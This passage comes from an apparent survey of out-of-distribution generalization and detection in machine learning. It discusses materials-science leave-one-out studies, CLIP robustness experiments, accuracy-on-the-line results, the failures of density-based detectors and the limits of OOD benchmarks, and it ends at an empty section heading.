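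More recent theory gives the causes separate terms. Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, study learners that output probabilities and may draw on several sources of data. They define the error e as the largest difference between the probability that the learner gives to any event and its true probability in the target setting, and prove a bound of the form

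Pr( e ≥ α + B + C + D ) ≤ δ

Here B stands for the limits of the model class, C for scarcity of data, D for shift, and α for a margin that the user chooses. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital wants to predict its patients' outcomes and can train on a few of its own records or on many from elsewhere. The outside records reduce C and increase D, so a wrong prediction could be due to scarcity or shift, and collecting more outside records would help only with scarcity. The bound can be very loose, and the paper does not use it to diagnose a real failure.

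Some error remains even when B, C and D are all zero. Suppose that the training hospitals and the hospital where the model is used come from the same pool, and that the learner has learned the pool's average exactly. The chance of an error of at least α is then at most V/α², where V measures how much the hospitals differ. If the probability of any event varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of at most 0.05, V is at most 0.0025, and the chance of an error of 0.2 or more is at most about 6%. A hospital with an error that large would look out-of-distribution to its doctors, although it came from the same pool as the others.

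## When a model succeeds: coverage, interpolation and scale under one name

The usual evidence that a model generalizes out-of-distribution is a good score on a test that differs from its training data. The model may have learned a rule that holds beyond that data, or the data may have covered the test cases after all, so that the model only had to interpolate between similar examples.

Suppose two programs learn to predict a car's braking distance, and the true distance in metres is the square of the speed in km/h, divided by 200. Both train on measurements at speeds from 30 to 60 km/h. One program finds the closest speed in its data and returns the distance measured at that speed. The other fits a curve of the form c × speed². At 100 km/h the true distance is 50 metres. The look-up program predicts 18 metres, the distance at 60 km/h, while the curve-fitting program predicts close to 50.

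A hundred times as many measurements between 30 and 60 km/h would make the estimate of c about ten times as precise. A 5-metre error by the curve-fitting program at 100 km/h would shrink to about half a metre, but the look-up program would still answer 18 metres. With measurements at speeds up to 120 km/h, both programs would pass a test at 100 km/h, but at 200 km/h the look-up program would answer 72 metres instead of 200.

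This is why "it needs more scale" is an ambiguous diagnosis. More data may improve the rule that a model has learned, or may only bring the test cases inside the region that the data cover. Larger datasets are usually more varied, so both tend to happen at once, and researchers can't tell from a better score alone which of them caused the improvement. (Scale can also mean a larger network or longer training, which leave the data unchanged.) To separate the two effects, researchers have to control which data they add or leave out.

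### Leaving out an element

Materials science suits such experiments because the periodic table offers natural groups to leave out. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) mainly studied predictions of a crystal's formation energy, the energy change when the crystal forms from its elements. They used three databases of computed energies, with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries. In each task, they trained a model on everything except one group of materials and tested it on that group. A group might be all materials containing a certain element, all containing any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or all with a certain crystal symmetry. This gave over 700 tasks, all out-of-distribution by the standard definition.

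The models ranged from simple to complex. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees and use hand-designed descriptions of each material. ALIGNN is a graph neural network, which represents a crystal as a network of atoms and bonds. The models also included LLM-Prop, a language model that takes text descriptions of crystals as input, and a neural network that uses electron density.

The main measure of accuracy was

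R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true energy of a test material, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average energy of the test group. A perfect model has an R² of 1. A model that does no better than guessing the group's average every time has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R².

On a random split of the middle-sized database, the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² of 0.996 and XGBoost 0.979. When Li and colleagues left out one element at a time, ALIGNN still exceeded 0.95 for 85% of the elements and XGBoost for 68%, although the training data contained nothing about how the missing element bonds with others. ALIGNN did even better on new crystal symmetries, exceeding 0.95 for every space group (a class of symmetry) they left out. Slightly distorting a cubic crystal puts it in a different symmetry class, so near-copies of the missing crystals remained in the training data.

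The main exceptions were hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. R² was negative for hydrogen and fluorine, but even these failures were partial. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. Someone who only wanted to rank oxygen compounds by stability could have used the predictions.

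Most of these models can handle an element they have never encountered because they describe an atom by properties such as its position in the periodic table and its electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons). A new element is then a new combination of fairly familiar values. LLM-Prop instead treats each element's symbol as a separate unit of text, with no built-in information about which elements are alike. It did well on the random split but was the worst model on most of the missing elements.

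Scale wasn't necessary for this kind of success. Li and colleagues built a dataset of only about 1,200 structures made of six neighbouring metals, from chromium to copper. With one of the six metals left out, XGBoost's R² was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

### Measuring coverage

To find out why most of the tasks were easy, Li and colleagues compared where the test and training materials lie in representation space. They represented each material by either the numbers that a trained network computes for it internally or the hand-designed descriptors. They then used UMAP to project these representations onto a two-dimensional map, where similar materials should end up close together. They estimated the density of the training data on the map by placing a small bell curve on every training point and adding the curves up. They count a test material as covered if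 the density at its location is above a fixed threshold, and otherwise as "representationally" out-of-distribution. If a test set merely differs from the training set in the distribution of some attribute, they call it "statistically" out-of-distribution.

| Left out of training | Test materials in covered regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 76% | R² much lower on the uncovered 24% |
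| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 on covered materials, near 0 on the others |
| Hydrogen (largest database) | 13% | R² of 0.8 on covered materials |
| The fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | R² of at least 0.95 with ALIGNN |
| Crystals with five or more elements | 92% | Smaller average error than on ordinary held-out data |

The magnesium and oxygen tasks each leave out one element, but the training data cover most of the magnesium compounds and few of the oxygen compounds. The measure also separates easy from hard cases within a task. Because it needs only the inputs, engineers could use it to predict a result before they know any of the right answers, rather than just label it.

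It is a rough measure, though. The threshold is a choice, and a two-dimensional map inevitably distorts some distances. Errors were smaller on average where the training data were denser, but individual materials often departed from this pattern. (Geometric definitions of interpolation can also classify the same cases differently.)

Coverage depends on the representation as well as the data. A network that has learned to describe magnesium by the right properties has learned something general, and that is partly why it represents magnesium compounds as similar to familiar ones. The same compounds would be entirely new to a program that gives every element an unrelated code. So even when the training data cover a test case, the model may have learned a good deal to be able to use them.

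### When more data make things worse

Li and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. For crystals with five or more elements, which the training data mostly cover, errors fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds in the Materials Project, errors grew as the training set went from 100 materials to 100,000. For hydrogen compounds in the largest database, the average error increased about fivefold between 10,000 and a million training materials. With the smaller training set the errors were centred on zero, but with more data the network increasingly overestimated the energies. It was probably learning regularities of hydrogen-free materials more and more precisely, and those regularities don't hold for materials that contain hydrogen.

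Longer training had a similar effect. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its error on ordinary held-out materials kept falling. In cases like these, it would be poor advice to scale up with more hydrogen-free or fluorine-free materials. Adding some hydrogen compounds might well help, but that would change what the training data cover. The experiments varied data and training time but not network size, and the team tuned the models for ordinary accuracy, so a different network or different settings might avoid some of the harm.

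The study was partly a response to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, a 2023 paper that reported "emergent generalization" to out-of-distribution tasks in a family of networks called GNoME. According to Li and colleagues, one of the paper's prominent examples was success on crystals with five or more elements after training on simpler ones. They reply that the training data cover 92% of such crystals, that boosted trees can also succeed on them, and that the error falls smoothly instead of dropping suddenly at some scale, as "emergent" would imply. But the GNoME paper also found clear improvement with scale on crystals from random search, which tend to be less stable than its training crystals, and the 92% figure does not apply to that result.

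Results are worse with other choices of test materials. Omee, Fu and colleagues (2024) built their own out-of-distribution tests for materials and found that graph networks did worse on them than on the usual benchmark. Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which models generalized poorly even between versions of the same database, and they call for more demanding benchmarks in the 2025 journal version of their paper. The claim that graph networks generalize out-of-distribution in materials science therefore holds for only some tests, and the share of test materials in regions the training data covers is a better guide to which ones.

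### CLIP and the missing sketches

A similar dispute concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. It can then classify a picture by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match.

CLIP became known for its robustness. On the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected, a typical model trained on ImageNet loses about 12 points of accuracy, while CLIP models lose about 6. But models that do better on the old test set usually also do better on the new one, so comparing the drops of different models can mislead. Researchers therefore often measure effective robustness, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write as

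ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here β is the line that predicts new accuracy from old accuracy for ordinary ImageNet models. The line in the previous section predicts that an ordinary model that scores 75% on the old test set will score about 63% on the new one. A CLIP model that scores 75% on the old set and 69% on the new one would have an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 points.

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of this advantage: the size of the training set, its distribution, language in training, language in testing, and the loss function. Earlier work had ruled out size by showing that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. To test the role of language, the team recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet images. A model trained with these captions was no more robust than one trained with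 class labels for the same images.

They also trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without using the captions, then taught it classes with labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, while a CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. That left the training distribution as the main cause of the robustness.

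This resolves part of the ambiguity in "scale". Adding images from the same source raises accuracy on both tests along the line, and only a different mix of images moves a model above it. But a different mix could help because its greater diversity leads the model to learn better rules, or because it contains images like those in the test. Fang and colleagues compared whole datasets, so their experiments couldn't separate these two explanations.

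Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to answer the question in their title, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, by removing training images that closely resembled test images. The training images came from LAION, an open collection of images and captions from the web, and the test images included ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. Similarity clearly mattered. A CLIP model was right about 35% of the time on sketches with no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% of the time on sketches with a near-duplicate there.

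For each test sketch, the team found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. A typical ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would score only about 14%. So CLIP kept about 31 points of its 36-point advantage after the similar images were removed.

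The paper noted that a model trained without the sketches of dogs that resemble a test sketch could still learn how drawings work in general from sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, closed much of this gap by removing the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier deletion were renditions.

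The team then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with models trained on other datasets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

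Models trained without renditions were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition test sets as models trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so within that range, adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. The 2024 paper concludes that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalization and says that its results directly challenge the 2023 study, although several people worked on both.

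The two experiments are easier to reconcile than that suggests. A model can do well on a sketch of a dog without having seen a similar sketch, as long as it has seen plenty of photographs of dogs and plenty of sketches of other things. It has then combined what it learned from each, which is more than looking up a similar case. But the test doesn't show that it could handle a style it had never seen.

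Some of the success remains when the style is removed from the training data. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing, although some of it may come from renditions that were missed. The team set its classifier so that about 2% of the validation images it accepted as natural were something else, and at that rate about a million of the 57 million images would not be natural. Adding a few renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than adding many more photographs did. But a model that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, so it had evidently learned something from photographs that also applies to drawings.

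The clearest counterexample to the coverage explanation is CLIP's performance on photographs of objects in unusual settings. The CLIP model trained only on natural images kept all of its effective robustness on a group of tests that includes ObjectNet, which shows objects in odd positions and against odd backgrounds. In the 2023 experiment, removing the 266,000 training images closest to ObjectNet's photographs lowered accuracy on ObjectNet only from 44.0% to 43.7%. Neither drawings nor close look-alikes in the training data explain why CLIP does well on these tests. The variety of its training photographs may explain it, but neither study isolated that effect.

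### Accuracy on the line

The line used to measure effective robustness is an example of "accuracy on the line", the pattern from the previous section in which models' accuracy on one distribution predicts their accuracy on another. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that even nearest-neighbour methods and random forests fall on the same line as deep networks. Across 1,060 models, a straight line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on a reproduction of its test set had an R² of 0.997, with both accuracies plotted on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%.

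This pattern makes many successes less informative than they seem. If a new model improves on the shifted test only as much as its accuracy on the ordinary test predicts, we don't need a special ability to generalize out-of-distribution to explain the improvement.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple theory of how a line can arise. Suppose that the examples of two classes form round clouds in a space with many dimensions, and that a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, besides moving the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, accuracy on P and Q then follows approximately

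Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_P)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on P gets about 82% on Q, and one with 99% gets about 95%. The random movement hardly matters, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on. This argument fails if the shift is aimed at the features that the models use. It can also fail if extra training data contain information about the shift, in which case a model may rise above the line, as CLIP does.

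Some real shifts don't produce a line. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the test images come from a hospital that is missing from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93, roughly as the theory predicts. On wildlife photographs from new camera sites, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

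The line can even slope downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to destroy the usual relationship. One experiment used handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue. With few wrong labels in the training data, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also did better on the shifted test, but with many wrong labels they did worse. In a similar experiment with satellite images, the line sloped upward again when training stopped before the models had fitted all the wrong labels.

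### Tests that let shortcuts pass

A model that relies on a shortcut should perform worse when the shortcut stops working. Yet Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that ordinary training performed as well as methods designed for new domains on all seven of their datasets. This could mean that shortcuts are a minor problem in practice, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the popular tests don't contain the kind of shift that would expose shortcuts.

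*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025), an article about this work, uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, inserted as treatment, and a model learned to use the tube as a clue.

Suppose that half of the scans in a dataset show a collapsed lung, and that a tube appears in 80% of those and in 2% of the others. A program that looks only for tubes is right 89% of the time. Another program examines the lung itself and is right 80% of the time everywhere. At a new hospital where tubes appear in 70% of the scans with a collapsed lung, the tube program's accuracy falls to 84%, which is still higher than the other program's. Patients who haven't been treated yet have no tubes, so the tube program calls all their lungs healthy and is right only half of the time, compared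 with 80% for the other program.

The new hospital and the untreated patients are both out-of-distribution, but only testing on the untreated patients shows which program has learned to recognize a collapsed lung, and there the ranking of the two programs reverses. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model depends on spurious correlations, meaning clues that stop working elsewhere. They show that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed accuracy on the line, and they call these benchmarks misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

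How much the criticism matters depends on what the benchmark is for. Someone who wants to identify animals at new camera sites can learn a lot from a test there, whether or not the results form a line. But a high score on that test is weak evidence that the model avoids shortcuts, since shortcuts may not have lowered the score.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can do better on an out-of-distribution test set as a whole but worse on some groups of examples within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard test sets for such groups and found them in widely used benchmarks. Some made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives a medical example from this work, in which chest X-ray models that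 were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. A search for such groups will find some by chance, so their size and what their members have in common matter more than their existence.

Making the shift harsher doesn't guarantee a better test, because researchers can learn to exploit how the shift was made. VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images, re-divides an existing dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A model that has learned to answer from the question's wording alone should therefore fail.

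Suppose the answer to questions beginning "Is there a" is "yes" 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in testing. A program that ignores the image and always says "yes" will score 20% on the test. But someone who knows how the makers split the data can write a program that always gives the rarer training answer, "no", and scores 80% on the out-of-distribution test, also without looking at the image.

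According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP aim specifically at its out-of-distribution test set. The paper calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A method whose designers use advance knowledge of how the answers in Q differ from those in P isn't doing domain generalization in the strict sense. On a new test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no", the program that always gives the rarer training answer would be right half the time.

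## Whether a single input can be out of distribution

The standard definition compares two distributions, but people usually apply "out-of-distribution" to a single input. Suppose that 10% of a pedestrian detector's training images show night scenes, and half of the images from a customer's car do. If 25 of the car's latest 50 images show night scenes, that is strong evidence of a different distribution, because a random sample of 50 training images would include at least 25 night scenes only about once in a trillion tries. But a single night image could easily come from either source. If both sources supply equally many images, a night image comes from the customer's car with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, and a daytime image with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%.

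Researchers have proposed several criteria for judging one input at a time, and these can give opposite verdicts on the same image.

### Impossible inputs and improbable ones

The strictest criterion is that an input is out-of-distribution if P could never produce it, meaning roughly that it lies outside P's support. Very little falls outside the support of a realistic P, since camera noise could in principle produce any pattern of pixels. The person pushing a wardrobe on a trolley, for example, was a rare sight but within the support. The criterion is also hard to check, because a kind of scene that is missing from 10,000 training images could still have a probability as high as about 0.03% (at 95% confidence).

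A looser criterion is that the input x has low density p(x). Multiplying the density by the volume of a small region around x gives roughly the probability of landing in that region. Generative models can estimate p(x) from training inputs. An old proposal is to train one alongside a classifier and withhold the classifier's answer when the estimated density is low.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model that calculates p(x) exactly, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher density. CIFAR-10 photographs that it hadn't been trained on averaged 3.46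 bits per dimension, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph from the training distribution.

Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher density. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits. A Glow model trained on house numbers instead did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than the house numbers.

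### The empty centre

The geometry of high-dimensional space explains how even a perfect model could produce such a ranking. Take a standard Gaussian (normal) distribution in D dimensions. At distance r from the centre, the density is given by

log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − r²/2

so it is highest at the centre. But there is very little volume near the centre, and the typical distance of a sample is about √D. With D = 3,072, that is about 55.4, and 99.7% of samples lie between 53.3 and 57.6. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density in this thin shell, yet in practice no sample ever lands there.

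A second Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation has samples in a shell at a distance of about 27.7, well inside the first shell. The first Gaussian's density there is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times as high as at its own samples. The two sets of samples are easy to tell apart, but a rule that flags low density would flag the first Gaussian's own samples before any from the second.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that images of house numbers similarly "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have about the same average pixel values, but the pixel variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Making images greyer, which lowers their variance, also raised the density the model assigned to them.

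Researchers dispute whether this is the whole explanation. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the observation that typical samples may lie outside the densest region. But Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models of Glow's type learn correlations between nearby pixels, which are similar in many kinds of image. The Gaussian example shows that a perfect model could rank house numbers above photographs, but it doesn't show that Glow was close to perfect. Averaging five separately trained Glow models gave nearly the same result, so bad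 luck in training is an unlikely cause, but all five could share a bias.

Flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones would catch the inner shell. But *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) reports that more sophisticated statistics based on the likelihoods of individual images also fail. The paper's method evaluates a batch of inputs together, which brings the problem closer to comparing two distributions.

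Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise the more basic objection that density depends on how we describe the input. Suppose that square image patches have sides of 10 to 30 pixels, with every length equally common. If we measure the patches by side length, every size has the same density. If we measure the same patches by area, the largest have a third of the density of the smallest. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable reversible change of description can rank the points by density in any order. It can also make the density equal everywhere, so that a test for unusually high or low density flags nothing.

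Defining the in-distribution region as one that contains 95% of the probability doesn't help either, because many different regions do. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the values within 1.96 of the mean form such a region, but so do the values more than 0.063 from the mean.

### Naming an alternative

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the house-number result is what basic probability should lead us to expect. Low density is a reasonable sign of an outlier, but whether an input came from some other distribution depends on that other distribution too. They recommend the likelihood ratio

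LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_in is the density under P and p_out the density under a named alternative. Among all tests that wrongly flag a given share of inputs from P, the one that flags the highest ratios misses the fewest inputs from the alternative. If a share α of all inputs come from the alternative, the probability that x is one of them is

α·LR / (α·LR + 1 − α)

For the night image, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. With α at one half, this gives the 83% calculated above. If only 1% of images come from the customer's car, the probability that this image is one of them falls to about 5%.

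The LessWrong post *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* describes a gambling venue where everyone uses loaded dice that land on six 58% of the time. The most likely sequence of rolls is all sixes, but a player who rolls only sixes will still look suspicious. A commenter suggests that people call something out-of-distribution when it is unlikely enough that another hypothesis becomes more probable. Twenty sixes in a row have a probability of about 1 in 54,000 with these dice, but a probability of 1 with dice that always land on six. Any particular mixed sequence is even less likely with the loaded dice, but no obvious kind of cheating explains it better.

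The likelihood ratio also avoids the problem with side lengths and areas, because a reversible change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Zhang and Wischik point out that even a plain density threshold is a likelihood-ratio test, with a uniform distribution over all inputs as the alternative. Anyone who uses such a threshold has therefore chosen an alternative, perhaps without noticing, and that alternative changes if they describe the inputs differently.

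A more accurate model of P can be worse at detecting inputs from another distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which P and the alternative are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 2. Under the exact density of P, a random draw from the alternative has a lower density than a random draw from P about 86% of the time. A model that wrongly places P's mean far below zero raises this to 92%, because it gives larger numbers a lower density and draws from the alternative tend to be larger.

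The alternative is usually unknown, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which alternatives matter. Some detectors learn from artificial outliers made by distorting the training images. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that such detectors fail on certain datasets. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans under "anything else", but could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

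### Outside the convex hull

Another criterion uses only the position of the training examples. Their convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun call a prediction interpolation if the new input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

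In high dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training examples. A theorem shows that when points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions and d is large, it takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples to enclose a new point. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion. Balestriero and colleagues found the same tendency in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 of the network's 512 features, 92% of CIFAR-10's test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 21% did, and with 30, almost none did.

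These test images come from the same source as the training images, and networks classify most of them correctly. A criterion that puts nearly every input in the same category can't explain why a model fails on some inputs and succeeds on others. Balestriero and colleagues likewise conclude that interpolation and extrapolation in this sense are poor indicators of how well a model generalizes.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that earlier work measured in the wrong space. Whether one point lies between others can depend on the space. If three cities lie on the equator, the middle one is between its neighbours on a map, but it is not on the straight line that joins them through the Earth. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then compressed the 128 values in each network's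 last hidden layer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

So the same image can be inside the hull in one representation and outside it in another. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. An input can be inside the hull and still be far from every training example. The coverage measure for materials avoids this problem, but it also depends on the representation.

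### New classes and wrong answers

Much of the research on detection counts an input as out-of-distribution if its correct label is not among the training classes. This criterion has more to do with meaning than with geometry. People can check it by looking at the input, and the result doesn't depend on any model. But users often want to know whether the model's answer is wrong, and a model can also be wrong about familiar classes.

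To separate these questions, *ImageNet-OOD* introduced a dataset of the same name, with 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. The images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's own, so they look similar in style. The researchers spent 26 hours removing doubtful classes and images by hand. They compared eight newer detection methods with Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple method, which uses the classifier's highest probability. The scores below are averages over 13 networks. Each is the chance that a detector ranks a random image from the first group as more in-distribution than a random image from the second, so guessing would give 50%.

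| First group | Second group | Simple method | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | New classes from another source | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet images | New classes in ImageNet-OOD | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | New classes in ImageNet-OOD | 46.4% | 41.8% |
| Correctly classified ImageNet images | Misclassified ImageNet images and ImageNet-OOD | 86.9% | 84.8% |

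The newer methods' advantage nearly disappears when the new classes come in the same style as the old ones. All the methods are more likely to flag a sketch of a familiar object than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. None of the newer methods beats the simple one at catching wrong answers. One of them, Max-Logit, was slightly better than the simple method at detecting new classes only because it ranked misclassified ImageNet images as more in-distribution, which makes it less useful for warning of errors.

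A further test used networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so no image should be more out-of-distribution for it than another. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones.

The criterion of new classes also has no sharp boundary. A classifier that has learned to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect be separating animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is an unusual example of a familiar class. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the puzzle of how many grains of sand can be removed from a heap before it stops being a heap. Some benchmarks count an "African bush elephant" as out-of-distribution because the training label was "African elephant".

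Long and colleagues propose measuring how far an image is from the training data instead of classifying it as in or out of distribution. They used CLIP's features to estimate differences in content and in style separately, and divided test images into eight levels of each. Most detectors' scores rose by nearly 40 points between the smallest difference in content and the largest. This is evidence that the detectors respond to content, at least when the differences are large. It also suggests that a benchmark's results depend heavily on how many borderline cases it contains.

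### The classifier's features and confidence

Most of these detectors use what a classifier has already learned. Some check whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, and others check whether the classifier has low confidence in its predicted label. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that neither check determines whether an input came from a different distribution.

In their example, someone shows an aeroplane to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. The classifier has only learned features that separate cats from dogs, because nothing in its training rewarded it for learning what distinguishes animals from aeroplanes. If it relies on pointed ears, for instance, it might mistake the tail fin for an ear and confidently answer "cat".

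In a small experiment, a network learned to classify CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. A detector then used the network's features to try to identify dogs as new. It ranked dogs as more unusual than familiar images only 53.7% of the time, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats.

The main experiment used four networks trained on ImageNet. For each, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that used the network's features to separate ImageNet images from out-of-distribution images. Unlike a real detector, the oracle had examples of both to learn from. It still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and some error remained with a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but it is a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might find differences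 that the oracle missed.

Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. A standard distance-based detector improved by more than 10 points on average when the team used the out-of-distribution images to choose which combinations of features to keep. But the combinations that worked best for one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others. So a detector's designer can't know which features to use without some idea of what inputs it will receive.

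A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably show whether an input is out of distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give, even though the photographs come from the training distribution. A network can also be confident about a striped texture that belongs to none of its classes. Across 14 models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of ImageNet images also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

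Researchers who work on detection can point out that detectors do far better than chance on many benchmarks. Li, Lu and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and Choi and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with a likelihood-ratio score that needs no outliers for training. Others instead try to catch wrong answers, for which a classifier's confidence is a more natural signal. *ImageNet-OOD* argues that finding new classes still matters for systems that keep learning. These are good reasons to keep using detectors, but a good benchmark score mainly shows that a detector works against the alternatives in that benchmark.

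Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers can also make it worse at recognizing familiar classes in altered images. In an experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, this training improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10 points. A pedestrian detector trained this way might become better at flagging strange objects but worse at recognizing pedestrians in fog.

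### Making the verdict specific

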